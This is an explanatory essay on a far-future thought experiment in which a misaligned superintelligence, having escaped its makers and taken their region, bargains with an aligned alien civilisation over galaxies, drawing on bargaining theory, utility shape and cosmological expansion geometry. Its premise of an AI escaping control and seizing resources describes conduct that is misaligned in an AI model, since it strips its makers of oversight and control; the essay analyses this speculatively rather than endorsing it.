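# Bargaining between a misaligned superintelligence and an aligned alien civilisation when they meet

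## The two parties and the bargaining problem

Bargaining between a misaligned superintelligence and an aligned alien civilisation is a thought experiment about the far future, in which two powers that have each spread across a large region of space meet at a border. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the people who built it. One power is a misaligned superintelligence, which pursues goals its makers would reject and has already taken control of their region. The other is a civilisation that also built a superintelligence but kept it working for its intended purposes. The two sides want different things from the same finite stock of stars, and they can settle the matter by agreement or by force.

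Nobody has observed an alien civilisation or a superintelligence, so everything written on the subject is conjecture. Much of it comes from short stories and forum posts. The firmer parts come from bargaining theory, which shows what follows from given assumptions but not whether those assumptions hold.

### Who meets whom

The inhabitants of one planet build an AI that escapes their control and uses the matter and energy around it for its own goals. The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Paperclips stand for anything that only the AI values. Such an AI has a reason to expand, since it can make more paperclips with the resources of more stars, and after it has used up its home system it sends probes to the next ones.

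Elsewhere, another species faces the same danger and avoids it. Its superintelligence does what the species would want, and the species expands too, for living space, safety, or reasons humans would not recognise. Contact is when the two expanding regions touch, or when the parties can first affect or signal each other.

Here, "aligned" means aligned with the aliens' own values, which may be ugly. In *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a science-fiction novella by the early AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a species called the Babyeaters has a moral code that requires them to eat their own sentient children. A superintelligence that served the Babyeaters faithfully would count as aligned even though it would protect this practice.

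The scenario has two versions. In the first, humans built the AI and lost control of it, and the aliens it meets are strangers to humanity. Humans take no part in the negotiation, so they get something only through others' preferences, either because the AI finds a reason to keep something of theirs or because the aliens ask for it. In the second, an alien species lost control of its AI, which meets a human civilisation that succeeded in aligning its own. Humanity is then the "aligned alien civilisation" (alien from the AI's perspective), and its interest in the outcome is its own share.

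The mathematics is the same whether the aligned side is humanity or an alien species, but humans should feel differently about the result. An extra galaxy for the aligned side serves human purposes if that side is humanity, but if it is an alien species, the galaxy is good by human standards only to the extent that the species' purposes overlap with ours. MSRayne's *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* (2022), a pseudonymous forum post, connects the two cases with the idea that if humanity pledges to oppose other species' runaway AIs, it can hope that other species make the same pledge about an AI from Earth.

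### Where the question came from

Yudkowsky's novella contains the central idea, although it has no superintelligence. Its opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, sets the story in a future where "AI never worked". A third species, the Superhappies, is considerably more powerful than humanity and proposes a compromise instead of war or a border. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* quotes their offer to "combine and compromise the utility functions of the three species", with compensation for every change demanded. (A utility function assigns each possible state of the world a number, higher for states the agent prefers.) Under the proposal, the Babyeaters would still eat their children, but only before the children become sentient.

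The term "values handshake" for this kind of deal seems to come from the blogger Scott Alexander. His story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017) is a repost of a version he dates to about five years earlier, and no earlier use of the term is known. In the story, a new superintelligence concludes within milliseconds of starting up that an older and stronger rival must exist. It negotiates with a simulation of that rival before they exchange any messages. The rival describes two possible settlements. Both parties can adopt an average of their value systems, which is the handshake, or the stronger can leave the weaker alone in its own star system.

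A later post of Alexander's, quoted at length on the LessWrong page *Value handshakes*, describes a paperclip-making AI from Earth meeting a thumbtack-making AI from the Andromeda Galaxy. If both know that the paperclip maker would win a war with 60% probability, they might merge into one AI that makes 60% paperclips and 40% thumbtacks. This is the closest the subject has to a standard example, though neither AI seems to serve its makers. It is also unclear how seriously Alexander meant the post. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of notes on it, points out that he published it on April Fools' Day and so gave himself room to deny it.

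Other work on compromise between rival values does not involve aliens. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues that agents with different values who compete for power may all do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting for a winner-takes-all prize. His proposals concern nations, ideologies and individuals. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines how far trade between people with different moral aims could produce a very good future, and how threats would affect that prospect.

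The most direct treatment of the pairing of a misaligned AI with an aligned civilisation is a 2022 post by MSRayne, which proposed that humanity commit in advance to hostility towards misaligned AIs. In the same year, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that a paperclip maximiser would not spare humanity out of a general spirit of cooperation, but allowed that kindly aliens might one day buy stored human minds from it.

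### What makes it a bargaining problem

Bargaining needs two parties, neither of which can simply take what it wants, so the scenario assumes that they meet as near equals. The AI in Alexander's story disagrees, reckoning that a rival older by even a few days would have an invincible advantage. A reader named Jules objected in a comment on the story, and the objection seems right. An AI may improve explosively at first, but once it has exhausted the easy gains in design, it can grow only about as fast as it can reach new matter, which the speed of light limits. Over a journey of millions of years, a head start of days then matters little, and position relative to resources and rivals matters more. MSRayne similarly expects all superintelligences to reach about the same speed of expansion once they have the best propulsion that physics allows. Both are guesses about technology. If they are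 right, the two sides meet with similar abilities, though not necessarily with the same amount of territory.

Let O be the set of all outcomes that the two sides could bring about, including every way of placing the border, every joint project and every war. For each outcome o in O, let a(o) be its utility to the AI and b(o) its utility to the aliens. Each side also has a fallback, which is the utility it expects if they reach no agreement. The AI's fallback is a₀ and the aliens' is b₀. Bargaining theorists call the pair (a₀, b₀) the threat point or disagreement point. In its standard form, the bargaining problem consists of this point and the set of possible utility pairs (a(o), b(o)).

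Two conditions narrow the field. Neither side will sign a deal that leaves it worse off than no deal, so any agreement must satisfy

a(o) ≥ a₀ and b(o) ≥ b₀.

If another outcome would be better for one side and no worse for the other, sensible negotiators will move to it. An outcome that cannot be improved in this way is efficient (economists call it Pareto-efficient, after Vilfredo Pareto).

Suppose that 100 galaxies are at stake, that the AI holds 60 and the aliens 40, and that each side values only the number of galaxies it ends up with. Suppose also that a war would ruin 20 galaxies and leave the other 80 to the winner. Under Alexander's odds, the AI would win with 60% probability, so its fallback is 0.6 × 80 = 48 galaxies in expectation and the aliens' is 0.4 × 80 = 32.

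The fallbacks add up to 80 galaxies. An agreement can save all 100, so it creates a surplus of 20 over what the two sides could expect without it. Any division that gives the AI between 48 and 68 galaxies, and the aliens the rest, leaves neither side worse off than war would. Keeping the current border, with 60 for the AI and 40 for the aliens, is one such division, but there are many others, and nothing said so far determines which one the two sides would choose. A treaty that gave the AI 55 galaxies and the aliens 35 would also be better than war for both sides, but it would be inefficient because ten galaxies would go to nobody.

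The two sides' gains can be added here only because both sides measure them in galaxies. Utilities in general have no common unit. Multiplying every number in the AI's utility function by a thousand would leave its choices unchanged but would change any sum that includes those numbers. Any claim about the size of the surplus therefore depends on which shared measure is used.

Each party may also care about what happens in the other's territory, in which case dividing galaxies solves only part of the problem. *Babyeater's dilemma*, a LessWrong post, imagines ten types of civilisation that care about what happens everywhere, including in places they will never see. In its model, a planet run on a civilisation's own best strategy is worth 10 to that civilisation, a planet run on another type's best strategy is worth 1, and a planet run on a compromise strategy is worth 3 to everyone. If there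 is one planet of each type and values add up across planets, each civilisation gets 10 + 9 × 1 = 19 when all ten follow their own strategies. Each gets 10 × 3 = 30 when all ten adopt the compromise, so every civilisation does better under the compromise.

If the model has only two of these civilisations, with a planet each, going their own way gives each 10 + 1 = 11, while the compromise gives each 3 + 3 = 6. The ranking has reversed, and on these payoffs the compromise is better only when there are at least five civilisations. Compromise is therefore not automatically efficient, and whether it beats separation depends on how good it is for each party and how many parties there are. Because the payoffs are made up, the example doesn't show that a real AI and real aliens should prefer separate territories.

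### Linear and saturating goals

How much a side gains from a deal depends on how much it values each additional galaxy. An agent has linear goals if it values each further unit of resources as much as the last. The simplest paperclip maximiser has linear goals. A hundred similar galaxies yield a hundred times as many paperclips as one, so it values the hundredth galaxy as much as the first.

Saturating goals are those for which each further unit is worth less than the last. Imagine aliens who want a secure home for a population of fixed size. A few galaxies go most of the way, and the rest are insurance. To put a number on it, let the value of a holding be the square root of the number of galaxies in it. Then 25 galaxies are worth 5 and 100 galaxies are worth 10, so the first quarter of the territory supplies half of the value. (There need not be a ceiling. Forethought's *Better Futures*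 separates bounded from unbounded views of value, and a square root is unbounded, but it saturates all the same.)

The difference appears once there is risk. A reader of Alexander's story, writing as aphyer, correctly observed that a linear paperclip maximiser would prefer a 50.001% chance of a whole universe of paperclips to the certainty of half a universe. An agent with the square-root goal would need about a 71% chance of winning before it gave up a certain 50 galaxies to gamble on all 100.

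Linear agents can still prefer a settlement to war. Aphyer's maximiser turns down an even half because its odds of winning are slightly better than even, but it would accept a share slightly larger than its odds. If a war would destroy anything at all, there is some division that both sides prefer to fighting, even if both have linear goals, provided that they agree on who would probably win and can trust each other to keep to the terms.

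Linearity removes a different source of gain, which is avoiding risk. Suppose that a war would cost nothing and each side had an even chance of winning all 100 galaxies. Two linear sides would expect 50 galaxies each from fighting and would get 50 each from an equal split, so they would gain nothing by agreeing. Two sides with the square-root goal would value the war at 5 each and the equal split at about 7.1 each. They would gain by agreeing, but only because the split removes the risk of ending up with nothing.

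Either party could value additional resources linearly or with diminishing returns. A misaligned AI might care only about keeping some number in its own memory at its maximum, so once it had built good defences, the last few galaxies would be of little use to it. A flourishing civilisation might hold that twice as many happy lives are twice as good, which would make its goals linear, like a paperclip maximiser's.

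The bargaining problem raises three questions. The first is how much each side gets, given what it holds and what it could expect without a deal. The second is whether the two sides divide territory, with each using its own region for its own goals, or pool their resources to serve a merged goal. The third is what remains for humans, especially in the misaligned AI's territory.

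## What each side wants, and how far alien goals would match human ones

Each side's share of territory depends partly on whether its goals are linear, so that it values each additional galaxy equally, or saturating, so that it values each one less as it gains more. This determines how readily it gives up territory. The content of the goals matters to anyone who has to live with the result, but the two sides could agree on the same border whether the aliens meant to fill their galaxies with music or with cruelty.

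### What the AI might want

The paperclip maximiser has linear goals only because the people who made up the example gave it linear goals. An AI that cares about a number in its own memory would want territory only to protect the computer that stores it. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, shows how quickly the returns to such protection diminish. If each of n independent safeguards works with probability p, the chance that at least one works is

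1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.9, one safeguard gives a 90% chance, two give 99% and three give 99.9%. The tenth raises the chance by only about one in a billion.

Vallstrom suggests that advanced societies, and the super-AIs he expects to succeed them, may have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies, which would explain why we see no aliens. But this doesn't follow for the AI in this scenario, which will devote a galaxy to even a billionth of extra safety if it has nothing better to do with it. The formula assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but a hostile neighbour could destroy many of them in one campaign. An AI with one computer to protect might therefore want territory mainly to keep up with the aliens, and it would value its last galaxy much more than the formula suggests.

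Saturating goals also differ in how fast they saturate. If value grows with the square root of territory, expanding from 100 galaxies to 10,000 makes the territory ten times as valuable. If value grows with the logarithm, the same expansion only doubles it. Vallstrom uses "diminishing returns" only for functions that grow more slowly than every root, which includes the logarithm but not the square root.

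An AI might also want several things at once, and a small goal that grows linearly with territory can determine how much it will trade for more territory, even if its goals mostly saturate. Suppose that it gets a million units of value from keeping its memory safe, which its first galaxy is enough to do, and one unit from each further galaxy of paperclips. When it negotiates over a border, another galaxy would change only the number of paperclips, so it will bargain as a paperclip maximiser would. It will also be very reluctant to fight, since a war would put the million units at risk.

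### Whether human-like goals saturate

The same question arises for the aligned side. Humans are the only available example of a species whose values an aligned superintelligence might serve, and they disagree on the answer. The sharpest exchange was in the comments on Soares's 2022 post arguing that a paperclip maximiser would not spare humanity. Commenters asked whether humans who had succeeded with AI would spend part of their wealth on those who had failed, which depends on how much they would miss what they gave up.

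Soares guessed that returns to scale might even increase, so that one large universe could hold more fun than the same resources split into two small ones, much as two people can have more fun in one room than in separate rooms. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought this was badly wrong. She expected a tiny fraction of the reachable universe to bring her close to her maximum utility, because meeting more people adds almost nothing once someone has a normal circle of acquaintances. She would take a guaranteed utopia of 100 million people, including herself and those she loves, over a gamble with a 99% chance of human extinction and a 1% chance of any outcome, however good.

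Her choice rules out linear goals. If extinction is worth zero, someone who valued happy lives linearly would take the gamble as soon as the best possible future held more than 10 billion of them, which is not many more than the number of people alive now. But the choice shows only that her utopia is worth at least 1% of the best possible future. Someone could make the same choice and still think that most of the value lay in the other galaxies, so the example is weaker evidence of early saturation than it looks.

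Another commenter objected that Kosoy had confused whether she would enjoy meeting people with whether it is good that they exist, and argued that people on the far side of the Earth matter even to someone who will never meet them. Kosoy answered that a person can care about everyone impartially and still value each additional life less than the last. She also granted that her own preferences are partial, and that things matter to her only if they have some causal connection to her life.

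The objection seems right about the example, though it doesn't show that human values are linear. The objection applies equally to some of the evidence Vallstrom collects, such as the finding that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. That finding concerns how much one person gains from more wealth, not whether twice as many satisfied people are twice as good, which is what matters when a civilisation can fill new galaxies with new people.

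Kosoy also argued more generally that if utility has no upper bound, tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs can outweigh every other consideration, and expected values may not converge. This is a serious reason to think that a coherent agent's utility has a ceiling, but the ceiling could lie far above anything the reachable universe can supply. In that case, the agent would bargain over galaxies as if its utility were almost linear. A participant in another forum discussion expected a low ceiling instead, because anyone who believes in a ceiling probably does so from common sense, and common sense would put a flourishing solar system more than halfway to it.

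Forethought's *The Saturation View* offers a reason for diminishing returns that doesn't depend on personal enjoyment. On many theories of how to value populations, the best use of a fixed stock of resources is a monoculture, a vast number of identical copies of a few ideal beings. Those who find this repellent may conclude that variety matters, and that each near-duplicate of an existing life adds less value than the one before. A civilisation with this view would value further copies less and less, but not necessarily new kinds of life, so whether its goals saturated would depend on how many worthwhile kinds there are.

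Soares was less committed to his position than the exchange suggests. In another comment on the same post, he expressed some sympathy for Kosoy's arguments and said he was pretty uncertain whether humanity's considered values have diminishing returns on "merely cosmic scales". Another commenter said he would be shocked if they didn't. No one in the discussion had evidence that could settle the question for humans, let alone for aliens.

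### How much aliens and humans might have in common

Soares made the fullest case about the content of alien goals in a second essay of 2022. He ranks futures by who controls them, defining each group's values as what it would want if it knew more, thought faster and were more like the people it wished to be. Humans with an aligned superintelligence come first, followed by humans without one, then a random alien species with its own aligned superintelligence, and last a random misaligned AI. He has a vague intuition that the value of the future falls by a large factor at each step. He thinks this would hold even if we excluded alien species that are sadistic or want their own version of paperclips.

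Soares places aliens above the AI because evolution shaped both humans and aliens. Natural selection favours whatever leaves descendants, but humans ended up wanting an assortment of things that once helped their ancestors reproduce, not just descendants. Aliens would have their own assortment, which might partly overlap with the human one. Engineers are likely to train an AI to do well at tasks they have chosen, and Soares sees little reason for the goals it picks up during training to resemble those of humans or aliens.

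Soares applies this to kindness. Humans' ancestors depended on more than their close kin, could not calculate exactly which favours would benefit them, and became powerful too quickly for natural selection to reduce the excess goodwill. A species with a similar history might also care about strangers. He doubts that engineers could reproduce the effect by rewarding AIs for proliferating in a simulated world, because the AIs' minds would still differ too much from an animal's.

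In his view, consciousness widens the gap, though less than one might expect. He thinks it arose through accidents of human evolution, and gives odds of only 1:2 or 1:3 that many advanced alien species are sentient. He is more pessimistic about AI, and puts a 90% probability on fewer than 1% of randomly produced superintelligences being conscious. He thinks the most common kind of alien has a history and a culture but no feelings, though it might be fascinating to talk to. He finds it plausible that humans, on reflection, would still prefer a universe with such creatures to an empty one.

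The aliens' advantage over the AI depends heavily on that preference. By Soares's estimates, someone who thinks that only experiences matter would value most alien territory about as much as the AI's. The aliens' advantage would then come from the minority of species that feel something.

Soares also guesses how common aligned civilisations are, supposing that one third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He thinks alignment is hard but not extremely hard, and expects a fair number of species to be smarter or better coordinated than humans when they face it. A hive-mind species, for example, would have no competitors to race against. His estimate would have been lower if humanity, the only known example, didn't seem so set on failing.

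If Soares's guess is right, and if neighbouring civilisations succeed or fail independently, then each neighbour of an AI from Earth has a two-thirds chance of being aligned with its own makers. For two neighbours picked at random, the chance that one is a misaligned AI and the other an aligned civilisation is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 44%, so such a pairing would not be rare. But Soares himself calls the two-thirds figure a wild guess, and his essay describes its probabilities as "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff".

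### How overlap could make things worse

A paperclip maximiser has no interest in suffering for its own sake. Aliens who care about children, social standing or punishment have reason to create minds that can suffer, and might want to treat those minds in ways humans would want to prevent, as Yudkowsky's fictional Babyeaters do. Humans could easily find the territory of such aliens worse than a region full of paperclips.

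Soares acknowledges that aliens who share more of humanity's concerns than an AI does are more likely to affect what humans care about, for better or worse. He expects both the best and the worst futures that non-humans produce to come mostly from conscious aliens. He guesses that the overlap helps on balance. He also thinks that alien futures worse than an empty universe are fairly rare, and that the chance of a future about as bad as physically possible is below half a percent. He offers little argument that such futures are rare, and admits that humans are a precedent for a species that is both sentient and sadistic.

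The ranking seems even less certain to those who care mainly about reducing suffering. Vinding, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, reports that Tomasik gives only a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. No alien species could share human values more fully than humans do, so if the odds are nearly even for human control, it is hard to be confident that control by a random alien species would lead to less suffering than control by an AI.

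The same reasoning applies to the AI if its makers nearly succeeded in aligning it and it took over with a slightly distorted version of their values. It might leave much of value in its territory, or it might fill the territory with minds and treat them terribly.

### What expansion selects for

The aliens at the border are the ones that expanded, so they are not a random sample of alien species. *What values will control the Future?* (Buhler, 2023) considers what this implies about their values. The central claim of the series it belongs to, the *Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, is that some values favour expansion more than others, and that those who hold them will, other things being equal, end up controlling more of the universe.

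The selection could happen within a civilisation or between civilisations. Within one, the colonists who most want to expand reach new systems first and pass on their outlook, until the colonists at the frontier value whatever keeps them there. Buhler thinks this effect would be much stronger than selection between civilisations, but it stops if the civilisation fixes its values early. A superintelligence that faithfully preserved its makers' goals would fix them, as would an AI that took over and kept its own goals. The only selection left would then come from competition between civilisations.

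A later post in the series argues that selection could work against concern for suffering. Colonists who care only about creating good things can set off at once, while those who also worry about causing harm may fall behind because they have to spend time and resources avoiding it.

It is unclear how strong any of these effects would be. Buhler himself raises the counterargument that almost any agent has reason to grab territory first and decide what to do with it later. He cites Carl Shulman's argument that a civilisation devoted to rich and happy lives would expand nearly as fast as one devoted to expansion itself. One commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* thought the effect between civilisations would be extremely weak. Another pointed out that with good enough propulsion, even mildly expansionist civilisations would travel at close to the speed of light, so the most expansionist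 ones would have almost no advantage.

If selection has some force, it should act on the shape of goals as well as their content. A species that wants a home of fixed size has less reason to keep expanding after the first few galaxies than one that values every galaxy equally, so the aliens an AI meets would be somewhat more likely to have linear goals than aliens in general. However, Buhler's counterargument applies here too, because a cautious species may expand just to keep others away.

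Will Aldred, another commenter, observed that natural selection, culture and the need to avoid self-destruction all narrow the range of values that a species can carry into space. But if the species loses control to its AI, he expects the AI's values to be closer to a random draw from all possible values. He starts from a different point than Soares, but he also expects humans to have more in common with evolved aliens than with a misaligned AI.

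In *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, Riché (2025) asks whether it would matter much if aliens had humanity's share of the universe. He proposes that other civilisations would eventually claim most of the resources that humanity left unused, and that they would produce about as much value per unit as humanity would. His best estimate of the share they would claim is 84%, and his conservative estimate is 64%. Both estimates assume that people should count the choices of their exact copies elsewhere in the universe as part of their own influence, which gives extra weight to crowded universes because they contain more copies. Without this assumption, Riché finds it mostly false that other civilisations would claim most of the unused resources.

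He gives two reasons to expect similar value. First, the contests that decide who shapes a spacefaring civilisation, from the chemistry of life to competition between companies, may have only a narrow range of possible winners. Second, all social species face problems such as free-riding, which favour reciprocity and fairness. He lists these pressures without reviewing the arguments against them, and ultimately relies on a principle of mediocrity, under which we assume that humanity's civilisation would do about as well as any other unless we have information that sets it apart.

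The weak point of the mediocrity argument is its standard for judging futures. Even if humanity is a typical species, human values are not a random draw when measured against a human standard. The same is true of an alien species and its own standard. Similar pressures might still make alien futures decent by human standards, but humanity being typical isn't enough to make them as good as human ones. Soares expects independently evolved value systems to differ enormously in what they achieve by any one standard.

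Riché's figures describe a region that humans leave empty. If humans lose control of their AI, the AI will already occupy that region when the aliens arrive. Riché therefore thinks his hypotheses would make preventing human extinction less urgent without making alignment less urgent. The aliens could get the AI's stars only by force or by agreement.

### Whether the aliens would bargain for what humans value

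What the aliens gain from the AI can have some value by human standards even if they pursue only their own goals and have never heard of humans. Suppose that humans would, on reflection, value an alien-run galaxy at a tenth of a human-run one and a galaxy of paperclips at nothing. Every ten galaxies that the aliens obtain from the AI are then worth one human-run galaxy. Someone who accepts Soares's ranking should therefore hope that the aliens get as much as they can from the AI. If the aliens resemble the Babyeaters, however, an alien-run galaxy is worse than a galaxy of paperclips, and every concession by the AI is a loss.

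The aliens would bargain over what happens inside the AI's territory only if their goals extended beyond their own. A species that wants only a secure home has no reason to care what the AI does with its own stars. Soares gives an example of wider goals in which humans, as the aligned side, meet a race of ant-people who are about to exterminate the Fuzzies, a weaker species on a planet within ant territory. He thinks humans should trade for the Fuzzies' safety. An alien civilisation with the same kind of compassion might trade for the survivors of an AI takeover.

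Nobody knows how common such compassion is. *Implications of ECL* (Finnveden, 2023) examines a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which an agent treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents far away will choose, and so has a reason to benefit their values. Finnveden's only claims about what aliens want are that they probably prefer more space to less and cooperative neighbours to belligerent ones, and neither preference is specifically about humans.

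Finnveden considers whether such reasoning could lead a misaligned AI to leave humanity something like a solar system. He concludes that this would require distant agents who specifically value preserving civilisations that had not yet built advanced AI, and who value it above anything else the same resources could provide. He means agents too distant to meet the AI, but the same condition applies to aliens at the border. They must prefer saving humans to anything else they could get from the AI in exchange for the same concessions, including more territory.

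Soares guesses that most aliens would not be happy to have met humans, and that many would be grudging trade partners who would kill humans if they could. He expects a smaller number to be friendly. Friendly aliens with saturating goals could most easily trade for something that benefits humans, since their last few galaxies matter little to them. But if expansion favours linear goals even slightly, these aliens are less likely to be the ones at the border.

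## How much territory each side holds when they meet

Three numbers fix how much space each side holds at contact: the distance D between their home systems, the speed v at which they expand, and the head start h that one side has over the other. Suppose for now that space is static, that both sides spread evenly in all directions at the same speed, and that the AI started first. The AI then fills a ball of radius R₁ and the aliens fill a smaller ball of radius R₂. The balls touch when

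R₁ + R₂ = D.

The AI's frontier also stays ahead by the distance it covered before the aliens set out, so

R₁ − R₂ = v × h.

Solving the two equations gives

R₁ = (D + v × h)/2 and R₂ = (D − v × h)/2.

### Shares at first touch

If the home systems are 1 billion light-years apart and both sides expand at 0.8 times the speed of light, a head start of 85 million years puts the AI 68 million light-years ahead. When the two sides meet, the AI's territory has a radius of 534 million light-years and the aliens' territory has a radius of 466 million. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so a radius about 15% larger gives the AI about 50% more space. The AI holds 60% of the combined volume and the aliens hold 40%, the same split as in the earlier example with 100 galaxies. With a head start of 250 million years, the radii are 600 and 400 million light-years, and the shares are about 77% and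 23%. If the aliens had started first, they would have the larger share.

A head start of 85 million years is less than 2% of the Earth's age, so a small difference in how fast two species evolved could easily produce it. By comparison, if the aliens delayed their expansion by a million years to make sure their superintelligence was aligned, they would lose only about a tenth of a percentage point of the combined volume.

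Each side's share depends on how the head start compares with D/v, the time an expanding frontier needs to travel from one home system to the other, which here is 1,250 million years. If the AI's head start were longer than that, it would reach the aliens' planet before they began to expand, and there would be no second party. Soares similarly says that aliens who evolved a billion years before humans are probably more than a billion light-years away. A given lead matters more when the home systems are closer. If they were only 100 million light-years apart, a head start of 85 million years would give the AI over 99% of the combined volume when the frontiers first met.

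MSRayne uses a simpler rule in *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, which is that the resources a superintelligence controls grow roughly with the cube of its age. This agrees with the geometry above, because each radius is just speed multiplied by age. In the first example, the AI is about 668 million years old at contact and the aliens' expansion is about 583 million years old. The cube of the ratio between these ages is 1.5, which again gives 60% and 40%. MSRayne points out that only the ratio matters, so two powers that are both ten times older would hold the same shares. (The post also assumes that the chance of winning a war is proportional to resources, which is a separate question.)

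### Where the border ends up

When the two regions first touch, they meet at a single point, and both are still expanding everywhere else. If each place belongs to whoever reaches it first, the final border consists of the places that both sides reach at the same moment. To reach any of these places, the AI's probes travel 68 million light-years further from home than the aliens' probes do. The border is therefore a hyperboloid, a surface whose distances from two fixed points differ by a constant amount. It is shaped like a bowl, with the home of the aliens, who started expanding later, inside it.

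The bowl-shaped boundary widens into a cone, and the later side gets everything inside it. If both sides could expand forever in static space, the cone would contain a fraction R₂/D of all directions, so the two sides' shares would approach R₁/D and R₂/D. These shares are proportional to the radii at first touch, not to their cubes. A 60/40 split at first touch would become about 53/47, and a 77/23 split would become 60/40. The cube rule therefore overstates the older side's advantage if the parties care about what they will eventually hold.

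All of this assumes that both sides expand at the same speed. If one side were always even slightly faster, it would reach all sufficiently distant places first. In static space, it would eventually surround the slower side.

### Correcting for cosmic expansion

Space is not static. Distant galaxies are moving apart, and dark energy is speeding up their separation, so any civilisation that sets out now can reach only a limited region. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, worked out what happens when two expanding domains block each other in such a universe. Olson measures distance in co-moving coordinates, which stretch along with space so that each galaxy keeps roughly the same position. An expansion that begins at time t₁ has by time t reached the co-moving radius

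r(t) = ∫ v/a(t′) dt′, taken from t₁ to t,

where a is the scale factor, which records how much space has stretched and equals 1 today. As a grows, each year of travel covers less co-moving distance. For a civilisation that starts today, the radius can never exceed about 16.7 billion light-years, even at the speed of light. At 0.8 of light speed, the limit is about 13.4 billion.

The border is still a hyperboloid in these coordinates, and Olson gives formulas for the final volume on each side. The last column of the table lists these volumes for the running example, with the later side starting today.

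| Head start | Shares at first touch (static space) | Final shares (static space) | Final shares (expanding space) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85 million years | 60/40 | 53/47 | 54/46 |
| 250 million years | 77/23 | 60/40 | 61/39 |
| 625 million years | 96/4 | 75/25 | 77/23 |

Cosmic expansion makes little difference to the shares in these examples. It matters more when one side started early in cosmic history, because galaxies were then closer together and a probe passed more of them per year of flight. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, derives the effect for a simplified universe without dark energy, in which the co-moving radius of a side's territory is proportional to the difference between the cube roots of the current time and the starting time. If one side began expanding 6 billion years after the Big Bang and the other at 10 billion, then at 14 billion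 years they have been expanding for 8 and 4 billion years. The cube rule gives a volume ratio of 8 to 1, while Kipping's formula gives about 12 to 1.

Olson was mainly interested in a young civilisation that sees an older one just beginning to expand and launches its own probes at once. By then, the older side has been expanding for as long as the light took to arrive. If the two homes are a billion light-years apart and both sides travel at 0.8 of light speed, the younger side covers only a tenth of the distance between them before they meet. At that point it holds about 0.1% of the combined volume. By Olson's formulas, its final share is about 9%.

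Faster travel for both sides helps the younger side only up to about 0.75 of light speed. Above that, the younger side ends up with less territory, because the older side has come much closer by the time its light arrives. Being farther apart gives humanity little protection. Over a wide range of speeds, humanity's final volume would differ by less than a factor of two between a neighbour just outside its own supercluster of galaxies and one 8 billion light-years away.

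Smooth spheres are a good approximation for regions hundreds of millions of light-years across, even though galaxies lie in clusters and filaments with large gaps between them. Olson tested this on a simulated map of 44,215 galaxies, limiting each flight to 60 million light-years. The shortest route to a galaxy was on average only 1.1% longer than a straight line.

### How far away the neighbours are

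The figure of a billion light-years for D was arbitrary. The best-known attempt to estimate the spacing is the "grabby aliens" model of Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021). *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* defines a grabby civilisation as one that expands at the same speed as all the others, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. The model doesn't distinguish between a civilisation and an AI that has replaced its makers, so its estimates apply to both sides of this report's scenario.

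The argument starts from the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early. It assumes that evolution must pass through n "hard steps" to produce a technological species, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within a time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to succeed. About 95% of stars outlive the Sun, some lasting roughly two thousand times as long, so most advanced life should appear long after today. Hanson and his co-authors propose that humanity appeared early because there is a deadline. They argue that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, leaving no empty space where new species could arise.

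The model has three parameters, and the paper estimates each from a different kind of evidence:

- The power n comes from the timing of major events in the Earth's history. The authors use 6 as a middle value and consider 3 to 12 plausible.
- The overall birth rate comes from treating humanity's date as typical of the dates at which grabby civilisations begin.
- The speed comes from the absence of visible alien territory in our sky. If aliens expanded slowly, we would probably see their domains before they arrived. If they expand at close to the speed of light, there is little time between seeing them and being overrun, so a species that still has its planet to itself will usually see nothing.

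Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Durham University's *Scientists’ model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) summarises the wait as roughly a billion years. An empty-looking sky isn't evidence against these figures. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson, 2018) also finds that civilisations could already have filled a substantial fraction of the universe without any being visible beyond the Milky Way.

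The running example falls within the range these estimates predict. Hanson and his co-authors assume a density of galaxies that includes very small ones. At that density, a ball containing 100,000 galaxies is about half a billion light-years across, and one containing 30 million is about 3 billion. The AI and the aliens in the 60/40 example would hold about 1.3 million and 860,000 galaxies when their territories first touch. If the assumed speed is wrong, these numbers change, but the shares need not change. In the model, halving everyone's speed halves the typical distance between neighbours but otherwise leaves the pattern of births in space and time unchanged.

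The hard steps are more controversial. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, re-examine the model's assumptions against Earth's geological history and propose an alternative with no hard steps. On this kind of view, complex life appeared late because Earth's environment took a long time to become suitable, not because evolution needed several unlikely events. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* acknowledges such alternatives but finds the hard-steps model attractive, partly because it gives the simplest explanation of why we see no other intelligent life.

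Kipping avoids the dispute by assuming that expanders appear at a constant rate per galaxy. If they have been able to appear since the universe was 4.5 billion years old and they travel at a tenth of the speed of light, one per million galaxies is enough to have filled half the universe by now. At close to light speed, one per billion galaxies is enough. At 0.8 of light speed, Kipping's figures imply a typical spacing of around 12 billion light-years, several times wider than the range Hanson and his co-authors give.

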